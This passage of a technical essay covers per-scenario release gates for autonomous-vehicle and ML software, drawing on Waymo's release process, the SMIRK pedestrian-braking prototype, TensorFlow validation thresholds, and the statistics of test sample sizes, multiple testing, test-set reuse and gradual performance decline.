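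The known cases are not a random sample either. Austin's violations became public because the district had cameras on its buses and police who issued citations. Outsiders record few other situations on the road, so a regression in how the cars treat wheelchair users, for example, might not become known outside the company. On the other hand, the press is unlikely to report an update that makes nothing worse, so someone relying on press reports would overestimate how often updates do harm.

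Cases where a gate worked are probably the hardest to count, because a company that finds a regression in one scenario during routine testing, fixes it and releases the update a week late has little reason to tell anyone. GPT-6.1, by contrast, attracted attention because OpenAI cancelled a major release.

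## How published release procedures set gates for each scenario

Waymo has published its general procedure for approving a release, although outsiders cannot tell how the school-bus fault got through its tests. Two other published designs supply details that Waymo leaves out. SMIRK, a research prototype for pedestrian emergency braking, includes numerical pass marks and results for each slice, and the TensorFlow documentation shows how a developer writes pass marks into software. All of these procedures depend first on which situations the engineers choose to test.

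### Choosing the scenarios

Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a system could hurt someone. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) identified two hazards for their prototype: it could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake when nobody was there. They judged a missed pedestrian more severe but false braking harder to control. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but can do nothing about a car that suddenly stops by itself. The tests therefore include cones and other simple shapes as well as people.

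The operational design domain then narrows the list. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even in this small domain, the car's speed and the pedestrian's appearance, position, distance, speed and direction can combine in 2,430 ways. The researchers cut these to 25 scenarios in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. For example, a child appears at every pedestrian speed and on each side of the road. But the scenarios may miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as a child running in from the left.

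Waymo works on a larger scale. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe how its engineers combine types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and traffic signals, then discard combinations that can't lead to a conflict or are outside the domain. They add complicating factors such as blocked views, steep slopes and a low sun. They check the list against crash databases, and also against video of crashes and near-crashes, because police reports contain little about the seconds before impact. When light fog was added to the domain, they reran all the scenarios with simulated fog.

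A company needs to add test scenarios when it expands to a new city. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo compared both areas with the suburb of Chandler, where it already operated. Its cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and in San Francisco they were 50 times as likely to encounter a crowd of more than 20 people. The engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd into the car's path or jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

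Test drives reveal scenarios that such planning misses. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on a moment when a test driver had taken over from the software. It found that 106, about a quarter, had no counterpart in its scenario collection, and added scenarios to cover them. Many involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already listed recorded drives as a source of test scenarios, along with closed-track recordings and scenarios that engineers create from scratch.

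Waymo also selects scenarios by difficulty, concentrating on those that separate a good driver from a slightly slower one. It does not try to include many in which an attentive driver would easily avoid a collision. Kusano and colleagues reason that adding these would not affect the comparison, because the car would avoid the collision too. That assumes the car can handle what a person finds easy, but an update might leave it unable to do so. Waymo relies on other methods to find such faults, including replaying recorded drives with the new software to look for situations that only the previous release handled correctly.

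### Searching for slices nobody has labelled

If the test cases already have labels, a program can try every combination of labels. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 16 invented loan applicants. The model is right for 81% of the applicants, but for only 67% of the men and 50% of the men aged 30 to 50. That last group has only four people, and a search can easily turn up an alarming slice that small by chance. Search programs therefore often ignore slices below a minimum size, and some also require a statistically significant difference. A minimum size makes safety losses easier to miss, since an average can hide the largest losses in the smallest slices.

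Images often lack the labels that such a search needs. Domino, the program from the first section, looks for weak slices without them in three steps, which Eyuboglu and colleagues call embed, slice and describe. First, a model trained on both pictures and text converts each test image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. A statistical model then groups images that are alike in content, correct label and prediction. Because it treats the label and the prediction separately, missed objects and false alarms tend to end up in different groups. Finally, Domino converts many short phrases into numbers in the same way and reports the phrases closest to each group.

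The researchers tried Domino on a standard image classifier that told cars from other objects. The classifier made 155 errors on 50,000 images. Domino's groups included photographs taken from inside a car, racing cars, police vehicles, and one group whose images seemed to have nothing in common. Since Domino found little more than a third of the slices planted to test it, an engineer could not conclude from a clean report that no weak slice exists. That test dates from 2022, and newer programs may do better.

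Domino examines one model, so it finds slice gaps. To find slice regressions, engineers need to compare two versions. Godfrey and colleagues describe programs, including SliceFinder and MLCube, that can subtract one model's error from the other's on each test case and then look for slices where the difference is large. Engineers should collect fresh cases for any slice the search finds before they set a pass mark. The program picks a slice because the candidate did badly on it, so the cases used in the search will probably make that slice look worse than it is.

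### Floors and margins

Once engineers have a list of scenarios or slices, they need a rule for each. An absolute floor on performance becomes a maximum when the measure is a miss rate. In the table, two invented rules apply to pedestrians on unlit roads. The floor allows a miss rate of at most 15%, and the no-regression margin allows the miss rate to rise by at most one percentage point.

| Baseline miss rate | Candidate miss rate | Absolute floor | No-regression margin |
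|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20% | Fail | Fail |
| 5% | 14% | Pass | Fail |
| 30% | 30% | Fail | Pass |
| 30% | 20% | Fail | Pass |

A candidate could almost triple the miss rate from 5% to 14% and still pass if the gate had only the floor. With only the margin, a baseline that misses 30% of pedestrians could be replaced for years by versions that miss just as many. A margin also allows gradual decline, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. If the miss rate rose by one percentage point per release, it would go from 12% to 22% in ten releases, and every release would pass the margin check. Engineers can prevent this by comparing each candidate with the best earlier version instead of the latest.

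Requiring both rules solves these problems but can block an improvement. A candidate that cuts the miss rate from 30% to 20% still fails the floor, so the worse version stays on the road. The developer could make an exception for improvements, or stop the car from driving itself on unlit roads until a version meets the floor.

TensorFlow's validation tool implements a floor as a value threshold, which can set a lower limit, an upper limit or both. It implements a margin as a change threshold, which limits the difference or ratio between the candidate's score and the baseline's. The developer specifies whether a higher or lower score is better. In one documentation example, which calculates scores for the whole test set and for slices by age, the AUC must be at least 0.7 and may not fall by more than 0.0000000001, which in practice allows no loss. TensorFlow's *tfma.MetricConfig* also has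 separate fields for thresholds on individual slices and for thresholds across slices, so a developer could set a tighter limit for unlit roads than for daylight.

A margin of almost zero would reject many harmless updates. Even if a retrained model is no better or worse on a slice, chance will lower its measured score about half the time. The right margin depends on the amount of test data, which the next section covers.

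### SMIRK's pass marks and results

SMIRK's requirements are absolute thresholds. Within 80 metres of the car, the system must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy, raise no more than one false alarm per thousand images and place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position. Within 50 metres, it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians. The accuracy figure comes from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York guide to making safety arguments for machine learning. The researchers checked that the figure was workable for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from how many injuries a given miss rate would cause.

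Engineers from one company led the detector's training, and engineers from another ran the final tests on images that had not been used to develop it. The detector alone raised about two false alarms per thousand test images, twice the limit. It passed only when combined with an anomaly detector, a second model that rejects images unlike the training data.

The anomaly detector reduced false alarms but made the system miss more pedestrians. The table shows the share of pedestrians missed in several slices, calculated from the counts that Borg and colleagues published.

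| Slice | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| At the edge of the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Men | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Women | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Children | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The number of men missed rose from 54 to 2,600, while the number of women missed rose only from 74 to 87. If the detector alone is the baseline and the combination is the candidate, this is a large slice regression. SMIRK's gate could not catch it because the gate has floors but no margins, and 3.8% is well below the 7% limit. The simulator has only a few human figures, so the extra misses may come from a single male figure or a single outfit rather than from men in general. Even so, a margin on this slice would have prompted someone to look for the cause.

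For pedestrians at the edge of the image, who are entering or leaving the camera's view, the system missed more than a fifth, three times the 7% limit. It still met the requirement because the limit applies to all pedestrians within 50 metres combined, and only 1,031 of the test images showed one at the edge. The detector alone missed 165 pedestrians at the edge and 165 within 50 metres, so these were probably the same images. If so, almost every nearby pedestrian the detector missed belonged to a group that made up about 1% of the total.

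Borg and colleagues required the system to identify pedestrians whatever their size, upright pose or appearance, but they attached no numbers to these requirements, which leaves the assessor to decide what counts as meeting them. They checked the children's slice against the numerical limits in their other requirements and found that it passed within the required distances. They recorded the edge slice in a log of known errors as an expected difficulty.

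Even a numerical pass mark can differ between the requirements and the results. Under one requirement, at most 1% of runs of five consecutive images may include more than one failure to detect a pedestrian, but the table of results uses a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, the observed figure was 2.3%, so the system met the limit in the table but not the one in the requirements. One of the two limits may be a misprint. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because the researchers published both the requirements and the results, which few developers do for a commercial product.

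### Comparison with an attentive driver

A fixed miss rate does not account for how hard a scenario is. If a cyclist swerves in front of a car two metres away, no driver could stop in time, and engineers learn little about the software from a collision. Waymo accounts for difficulty by running a model of a human driver through the same scenario. The model driver is sober and always watching the conflict, so it is more consistently attentive than any real driver.

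Its response time comes from a straight line fitted to data on human drivers:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, so the model driver reacts faster to a sudden event than to a gradual one. Waymo uses a smaller intercept for scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with other vehicles, which makes the model driver quicker and the test harder. The simulation also tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, whereas a real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome. According to Kusano and colleagues, an earlier Waymo study found that this model driver could prevent 84% of the serious injury risk in reconstructed fatal crashes that another road user had started.

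For San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, defined by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. In every group, the car had to do at least as well as the model driver on both collisions and serious injury events. It also had to do so across all vehicle scenarios combined and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. The car passed all 74 comparisons.

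A simulated crash counts as a serious injury event if the predicted probability of serious injury reaches a threshold. The threshold is 5% for crashes between vehicles, 10% for most people outside a car and 1.5% for children on foot. The threshold for children is lower because the injury model did not account for age, and a car is likely to strike a child differently from an adult.

Comparison with a model driver is good at finding collisions that a careful person would have avoided, but weaker at detecting regressions. Suppose the baseline avoids 30 collisions in a group that the model driver does not, and the candidate avoids none of them. The candidate is now level with the model driver and passes, although it has lost the baseline's entire advantage. In an average group of about 370 scenarios, the car could also crash in 15 where the model driver does not and still pass, if it avoided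 a collision in 15 others where the model driver crashed.

Favarò and colleagues (2025) describe a slightly different rule. Each scenario adds a positive, neutral or negative gap to its group's score, and each group has its own pass mark. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the pass marks, so readers can't tell whether every group must still match the model driver, as in 2022, or some may now fall short.

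### Zero tolerance for named failures

A developer may decide not to tolerate even one instance of some failures. Austin's school district took that position on illegal passes of its buses. A zero-tolerance rule works best when engineers can define the failure exactly and a competent system should always avoid it. A rule against missing any pedestrian in any image would block nearly every release, because retraining always turns some correct answers into wrong ones.

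SMIRK's driving tests used a nearly zero-tolerance rule. The system had to start braking in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and in none of the 13 with a cone, cube or other shape. It passed, but in two of the pedestrian scenarios the car still hit the person. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 metres per second when it struck them. Perhaps no system could have stopped in time. Both collisions counted as passes because the rule only required the car to start braking.

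A list of forbidden failures also includes only those someone has thought of. Before the tests with reflective clothing, few engineers would have listed failing to brake for a person wearing reflective strips. A run of successes is also limited evidence that a failure never happens, particularly if the test repeats only a few scenarios.

### What happens after a failure

The effect of a pass mark depends on what happens after a failure. A blocking gate stops the release until engineers fix the problem. A failure may instead go to a committee, which can approve the release anyway, or only appear in a report.

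If a candidate misses a threshold, TensorFlow's tool sets a value called "validation_ok" to false and records the threshold and the observed score. The developer decides whether their release system stops the release in response.

Waymo relies mostly on review. Six of its twelve criteria concern how the car is likely to perform: collision avoidance, predicted collision rates, improper stops and strandings, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near vulnerable road users, and situations with a high potential for injury. The traffic-rules criterion can include the success rate per encounter, a measure that would suit stopped school buses. Four more mainly concern whether the company has done its safety work properly, such as analysing hazards, verifying requirements, tracking known risks and monitoring cars in service. The other two cover cybersecurity and the handling of software bugs according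 to the worst harm they could plausibly cause.

The person responsible for each method writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior managers considers the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can approve the release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, limiting the fleet's mileage, assigning less of that mileage to some cities, or introducing the software gradually. New criteria are usually for information only at first, and may become part of the formal review once the company trusts them.

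No criterion automatically outranks the others, and Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk. They add that one event can still block a whole deployment or restrict one already under way, and that both have happened. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets for each criterion before the evaluation, but it has no fixed rule for combining the results. A candidate can miss a target and still be approved, so most of the criteria are not strictly release gates.

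### Whether good results elsewhere can excuse a failed scenario

Waymo defends this approach by arguing that overall measures and checks on particular events serve different purposes. An overall collision rate lets a developer judge how much risk remains in total, while comparisons in particular scenarios guard against one of them contributing an unreasonable share. Kusano and colleagues add that it would be impractical to require the car to beat the model driver in every variation of every scenario, partly because the model driver always gets the best of three manoeuvres. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of measure a false one, and reject the idea that it reflects a philosophical dispute between maximising total benefit and judging each action on principle.

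This is a good argument for collecting both kinds of evidence, but it does not settle what to do when they conflict. Suppose a candidate's predicted collision rate falls by a tenth while its score with cyclists at junctions drops below the minimum. A blocking gate would prevent release until the engineers fixed the problem with cyclists. A board that weighs all the evidence together could decide that the overall gain matters more, in effect using a weighted average without writing down the weights.

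Test scores can mislead, which is an argument for using judgment in release decisions. When Waymo compared its San Francisco candidate with the previous release, it found more simulated collisions in one group of scenarios where pedestrians crossed in front of the car. Its engineers found that the new software braked early and hard where the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Measured against the model driver, the candidate was only one collision worse, because the car's new behaviour also changed when the model driver began to react. The group still met its pass mark, and Waymo accepted the result as a sign of more cautious driving. A strict no-regression margin might have blocked the release and kept the older software, which passed closer to pedestrians, on the road.

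The engineers' explanation may well have been right, but they arrived at it after seeing the result, and Waymo ran no further tests to check it. A team under pressure to release could explain away a real regression just as plausibly. Waymo has some protection against this, because the people who write its safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and another reviewer checks their work. A stricter procedure would let the board override a failed scenario group only after new tests had confirmed the explanation. Outsiders cannot count how often Waymo has approved a release that missed a target, because it does not publish its targets.

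## How much test data a threshold needs

A release gate compares measured scores with a threshold, and every measured score contains some chance error. The gate can therefore stop a candidate that is no worse than the baseline (a false block) or let through one that is worse (a false pass). Moving the threshold makes one mistake rarer but the other more common. Reducing both requires better evidence, which usually means more test cases.

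### False blocks and false passes on unlit roads

In the three-slice example, the baseline missed 12% of pedestrians on unlit roads at night. Suppose the engineers want to catch a candidate that misses 14%. They accept a 5% chance of blocking a candidate that is exactly as good as the baseline, and they want an 80% chance of blocking the worse one, which statisticians call 80% power. If each version runs on its own independent set of pedestrians, the number needed for each is

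n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.02²

or about 3,500. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% error rate and the 80% power. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two miss rates. The denominator is the square of the rise the engineers want to detect, so halving that rise roughly quadruples the number of cases.

With 3,500 cases per version, this gate blocks a candidate if its measured miss rate is more than about 1.3 percentage points above the baseline's. If the engineers lowered the threshold to one point, they would have roughly a one in ten chance of passing the 14% candidate, and about the same chance of blocking a candidate exactly as good as the baseline. If they blocked any measured rise, they would pass the 14% candidate less than 1% of the time but would also block half of the candidates that were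 exactly as good as the baseline.

Few test sets are large enough. Only 3% of the pedestrians in the example were on unlit roads, so a test set with the same mix would need about 117,000 pedestrians to include 3,500 on unlit roads. The example had 300 on unlit roads, which is enough to detect the rise from 12% to 20%, since that takes about 260 cases per version. A test with 300 cases would detect a rise to 14% only 18% of the time.

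### Counting flips

Engineers would normally run both versions on the same images and can then use McNemar's test, which considers only the positive and negative flips. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example with 20 cases. The new method fixes eight of the old one's errors and breaks one case that the old one got right, and the results match on the other 11. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as eight to one, in either direction, would happen about 4% of the time.

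The number of cases needed depends on how often the versions disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) derives a formula for the smallest difference a paired test can reliably detect. Rearranged for the number of cases, and with the one-sided 5% level used here, it becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of cases that flip / (difference in miss rate)²

If the two versions' misses were unrelated, one version would find and the other would miss about 23% of the unlit pedestrians, and the engineers would again need 3,500 pedestrians. But Yan and colleagues compared two training runs of one image classifier and found that only 30% as many images went from right to wrong as would if the errors were unrelated. If the same held for the detector, 3.7% of pedestrians would go from found to missed and 1.7% from missed to found, and about 830 pedestrians would be enough.

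That fourfold saving is probably optimistic. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of language models. The paired test needed fewer cases for every pair, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39, with a median of 2.15.

A paired test on a small set can still miss a large loss. In one comparison from the long-video paper, two set-ups disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, with 18 favouring one and 17 the other. This near-even split does not show that the two perform equally well, because a test of that size has 80% power only for differences of at least 8.3 percentage points.

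Pairing also saves labelling. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a system that runs such checks each time a developer submits a new model. They point out that engineers can find the cases on which two versions disagree without knowing the right answers, then label only those. If the versions differ on 10% of cases, about 2,200 labels per release are enough to measure the change in accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. The researchers estimate that this takes three hours at five seconds a label, though drawing boxes around people in dark images would take longer. Labelling only disagreements doesn't reveal pedestrians that both versions miss, so engineers can use this method to check a no-regression margin but not an absolute floor.

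Some systems also produce flips without any change of version. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed problems twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. In six of the seven other retests, at most one verdict changed. A team that tests such a model should first run the baseline twice to learn how many flips to expect by chance.

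### Failures that should almost never happen

Engineers want to show that the rate of some failures, such as driving past a stopped school bus, is close to zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails at fewer than 0.1% of stopped buses, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 encounters in total, and two failures raise it to about 6,300.

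SMIRK, the research prototype, started braking in all 25 of its pedestrian scenarios. Even if those scenarios had been a random sample of what the car would meet, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

A rule of no failures in 3,000 cases also blocks many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Even at 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, the gate would block it about one time in four. To pass good systems reliably, a developer has to run more cases and allow a few failures.

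### Forty gates at once

Suppose a developer sets a separate gate on each of 40 slices, and each gate has a 5% chance of blocking a candidate that performs the same as the baseline. If the slices are independent, the chance that the candidate passes all 40 gates is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the developer would block it about 87% of the time. Real slices overlap, so their chance errors tend to move together and the false-block rate would be lower, though probably still far above 5%.

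The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each slice then blocks only on a result that would occur by chance 0.125% of the time, and the overall rate of false blocks returns to about 5%. But the correction also increases false passes. With 3,500 cases per version, each gate would catch a rise from 12% to 14% only 30% of the time. Getting back to 80% would take about 8,400 cases per version on every slice, or nearly 340,000 across all 40.

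Holm's method, which the paper on mechanical limits applies to its own 40 tests, is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/40, the second with 5%/39 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This makes regressions easier to detect when a candidate has regressed on several slices, but a regression on only one slice still has to meet the Bonferroni threshold of 5%/40.

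Engineers can also divide the 5% unequally. If they gave half of it to unlit roads because failures there do the most harm, that slice would need about 4,400 cases per version instead of 8,400. The other 39 gates would share the remaining half and would miss more safety losses.

Extra gates add proportionately less to the cost if the developer already demands very reliable results. Renggli and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the errors:

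n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here δ is the chance of error and ε is the tolerance. Measuring one accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes about 46,000 labels. If a gate has several conditions, their system divides δ among them. With 40 conditions, the requirement rises by only 40%, to about 64,000 labels, because it depends on the logarithm of δ.

### Requiring evidence that a candidate is no worse

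The gates so far pass a candidate unless there is evidence of harm, so a team that collects little data will pass almost any candidate. A non-inferiority test instead passes a candidate only if the data rule out a loss as large as a margin the engineers choose, here two percentage points, with a 5% chance of error. The table compares the two rules on unlit roads, where the baseline misses 12% of pedestrians and each version is tested on different pedestrians.

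| Rule | Pedestrians per version | Blocks an unchanged candidate | Passes a candidate that misses 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if there is evidence of harm | 300 | 5% | 82% |
| Block if there is evidence of harm | 3,500 | 5% | 20% |
| Pass only if non-inferior | 300 | 81% | 5% |
| Pass only if non-inferior | 3,500 | 18% | 5% |

The choice matters most when data are scarce. With 300 pedestrians, the first rule offers almost no protection against a two-point loss, and the second blocks most candidates with no loss. For a slice where a miss is likely to kill someone, the second is the safer default because it blocks a release when there is too little data, rather than allowing it.

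Renggli and colleagues give users the same choice. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, their system marks the result as unknown, and the user has decided in advance whether that counts as a pass or a failure.

If a candidate must show non-inferiority on all 40 slices, the engineers don't need a Bonferroni correction to limit false passes. A candidate that has lost two points on unlit roads must still pass the test for unlit roads, however many other tests there are. But requiring 40 passes makes false blocks more likely. If each test passes an unchanged candidate 80% of the time, that candidate will almost never pass all 40. Giving it an 80% chance of passing them all would take about 9,200 cases per version on each slice.

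Sequential tests can reduce the average amount of data, because the engineers look at the results at planned points and stop early if the answer is clear. They cannot simply repeat an ordinary test, because five looks at the usual two-sided 5% level raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, use group-sequential tests, which spread the permitted error over all the looks. With five looks, a candidate whose miss rate had risen from 12% to 20% would almost certainly fail at the first look, after 700 pedestrians per version. A candidate close to the threshold may need the full sample, which must be roughly a quarter larger than in a test with one look.

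A hierarchical model borrows data from related slices. It estimates the change on a slice as a compromise between that slice's own result and the average of the others:

estimate = w × change on this slice + (1 − w) × average change on related slices

The weight w is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ is the chance error in the slice's own result and τ is how much true changes typically vary between slices. In the three-slice example, the miss rate rose by 8 points on unlit roads and fell by 1 point in each of the other two slices. With 300 unlit pedestrians per version, σ is about 3 points. If the engineers assume that τ is 1 point, w is 0.1 and the estimated miss rate on unlit roads falls by 0.1 points. If they assume that τ is 3 points, it rises by 3.5 points. Two or three slices are too few to determine which assumption is right. Pooling works well when slices tend to improve or decline together,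 but it can erase a loss confined to one slice, which is what slice gates are meant to find. It is better suited to deciding where to collect more data than to passing a slice whose own result looks bad.

### Small losses that add up

Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline that a margin allows when each release becomes the baseline for the next. Feng and colleagues studied it because the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting medical software makers update their products under a pre-approved procedure.

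In one simulation, a developer's proposals gradually got worse. Each proposal lost 2.5 percentage points on either sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) or specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the software correctly clears) and gained 1.25 on the other. The gate's margin was 5 points on both measures. When the gate compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, average sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 over 200 rounds, so the miss rate rose from 21.2% to 28.5%. Specificity fell almost as far. When the gate compared every proposal with the original version, sensitivity ended at 0.779.

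A fixed reference limits the total loss, but it allows a product to lose improvements made since the original. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. Sensitivity started at about 0.70 and ended at 0.749 with the gate that used only the original as its reference, and at 0.799 with one that compared each proposal with every previously approved version. Comparing proposals with only the latest version did about as well, at 0.801, so that method is weak mainly when proposals keep getting slightly worse.

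If engineers use the best earlier version as the reference, they should rerun it on the new test cases instead of relying on its old score, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. If ten equally good versions were each tested on a separate set of 3,500 unlit pedestrians, the highest score would be about 0.8 points too high, a large part of a two-point margin.

### Errors that more cases do not remove

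All these calculations count independent cases, and frames from one video are far from independent. A detector that misses someone in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. If each pedestrian appears in m frames and the results for those frames have a correlation of r, the data are worth

number of frames / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent cases. In the KAIST collection, each pedestrian has about 87 marked boxes on average. With a correlation of 0.5, all 103,128 boxes, day and night, would be worth about 2,300 cases. Labelling more frames of the same people adds little. Engineers need more people, on more roads and nights, and should calculate the uncertainty by treating each person or drive as a single unit.

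Simulation can supply thousands of different pedestrians cheaply, but simulated darkness may lack the sensor noise and headlight glare of a real road. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. If the simulator makes detection easier by the same amount for both versions, the error cancels out in a no-regression comparison but still affects a test against an absolute floor. The error may not cancel out if the candidate was trained on images from the same simulator, because it will probably improve more in simulation than on the road. Engineers can check by running both versions on a few hundred real night images, which would reveal a large discrepancy but not one of two points.

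Reusing a test set creates a different bias. Each time developers learn whether a candidate passed, they can adjust the next one, and after many attempts they may have fitted the model to those test cases. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who deliberately exploited this. The starting model was already ideal, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, each at the 10% significance level, and learned only whether each one passed. The gate approved at least one worse model in 75% of the simulations. According to the gate, AUC had risen by at least 0.02 by the end, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

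A developer can guard against this by collecting more cases. After H pass-or-fail answers there are 2ᴴ possible histories, and each could lead the developer to build a different next model. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) therefore divides the permitted chance of error by 2ᴴ, or by only H if the developer never learns the results. For 32 models and the one-point tolerance above, Renggli and colleagues calculate that the test needs about 63,000 labels if the results stay secret and 157,000 if they do not. They also propose letting the developer learn every result but having the team replace the test set after the first pass. Until then every answer has been "fail", so there is only one possible history and 63,000 labels are enough.

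These figures are for the worst case, in which a developer tries to fit the hidden test set. Most developers are only trying to improve the model, and a correction designed for the worst case rejects some of their good updates. In a second simulation by Feng and colleagues, the developer retrained on new data and could test 15 updates on the same 800 cases. Under a Bonferroni correction, two updates passed on average. Under the best alternative, 5.5 did. That method carried the error allowance from each approved update over to later tests and accounted for how similar successive models were. It also required the developer to set out a plan for the updates in advance.

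Separate results for each slice reveal much more than a single pass or fail. If developers see 40 answers for each of 32 releases, the same worst-case formula requires about 4.5 million labels. No ordinary developer would exploit the results as thoroughly as in this worst case, but the figure is a reason to keep two test sets. Engineers can study one in as much detail as they like to find out what went wrong, and use the other only to decide on releases.

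### Slices of unequal difficulty

A single threshold for every slice can be too loose for an easy slice and impossible for a hard one to meet. In the three-slice example, the baseline missed 4% of pedestrians in daylight and 12% on unlit roads. With a limit of 10% everywhere, the daylight miss rate could more than double and still pass, while the unlit slice would fail even if nothing had changed. Allowing the same increase on every slice is also uneven, because two points is half of the daylight miss rate but only a sixth of the unlit one. To detect a rise of a sixth in daylight, from 4% to about 4.7%, engineers would need about 11,500 cases per version, more than three times as many as for the same relative rise on unlit roads.

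Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups whose inputs differ. They suggest comparing a group with the whole population, reweighted so that its inputs resemble the group's. Suppose a detector misses 2% of nearby pedestrians and 20% of distant ones, in any light. If 80% of pedestrians are nearby in daylight but only 40% are on unlit roads, the detector will miss 5.6% of pedestrians in daylight and 12.8% on unlit roads. Reweighting by distance would remove the gap, so the engineers should work on detecting distant pedestrians rather than on detection in the dark.

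Even with this explanation, the detector still misses 12.8% of the people on the unlit road, and a limit based on acceptable harm should apply to that figure. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that reweighting can make a poor model look acceptable, because a model that handles distant pedestrians badly in every kind of light shows no gap after reweighting.

Some developers judge a system by its worst slice, but that score depends on how many slices they define. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, studied this with photographs redrawn in different visual styles, where each combination of subject and style forms a group. For n groups whose accuracies vary independently around the same average, they put the expected accuracy of the worst at

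average − standard deviation × √(2 ln n)

The formula overstates the drop when there are few groups, but it gets the direction right. For 40 normally distributed groups, it gives 2.7 standard deviations, and the correct figure is about 2.2. Suppose a detector misses 12% of pedestrians on every slice, and a team tests it on 1,200 pedestrians. If the team divides them into four slices of 300, the worst slice will have a measured miss rate of about 14% on average. With 40 slices of 30, the worst will average about 26%. A team that added slices to be more careful could mistake this increase for a decline in safety.

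Mussard and colleagues propose averaging the three worst groups when choosing training settings. With 64 groups, the models chosen this way had better accuracy on their single worst group in five of six data sets, though some of the gains were within the margin of error. The three-group average is steadier because it depends less on chance results in any one group. As a release gate, it would have the same problem as an overall average on a smaller scale, since gains on the other two slices could offset a serious loss on unlit roads.

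## What strict gates cost and what they prevent

When a gate blocks a candidate, the cars keep running the baseline and missing people the candidate would have detected. The number of these misses depends mainly on how long the block lasts and whether the developer could release the candidate in some conditions but not others.

### The case for releasing early

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting concerns the introduction of self-driving cars, not updates to them. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared two policies for RAND, an American research institute. One allows automated cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they ran 500 scenarios that varied when the cars arrived, how fast people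 adopted them and how fast the cars improved.

In the short term, introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in "nearly all conditions", as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, waiting led to a similar number of deaths at best, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

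The basic arithmetic is simple:

lives saved per year = road deaths without automation × share of driving automated × safety advantage

The United States had roughly 35,000 road deaths a year when RAND did the work. At that rate, cars that are 10% safer and do 10% of the driving save 350 lives a year, so the first years contribute little. Most of the benefit comes later, because starting early makes both adoption and improvement happen sooner.

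A simplified calculation with invented inputs shows how much each of these matters. Suppose the cars are 10% safer than human drivers today and gain five percentage points a year until they are 90% safer. After release, they take over another 2% of all driving each year. The table compares the 30-year results of releasing them now with those of waiting until they are 75% safer.

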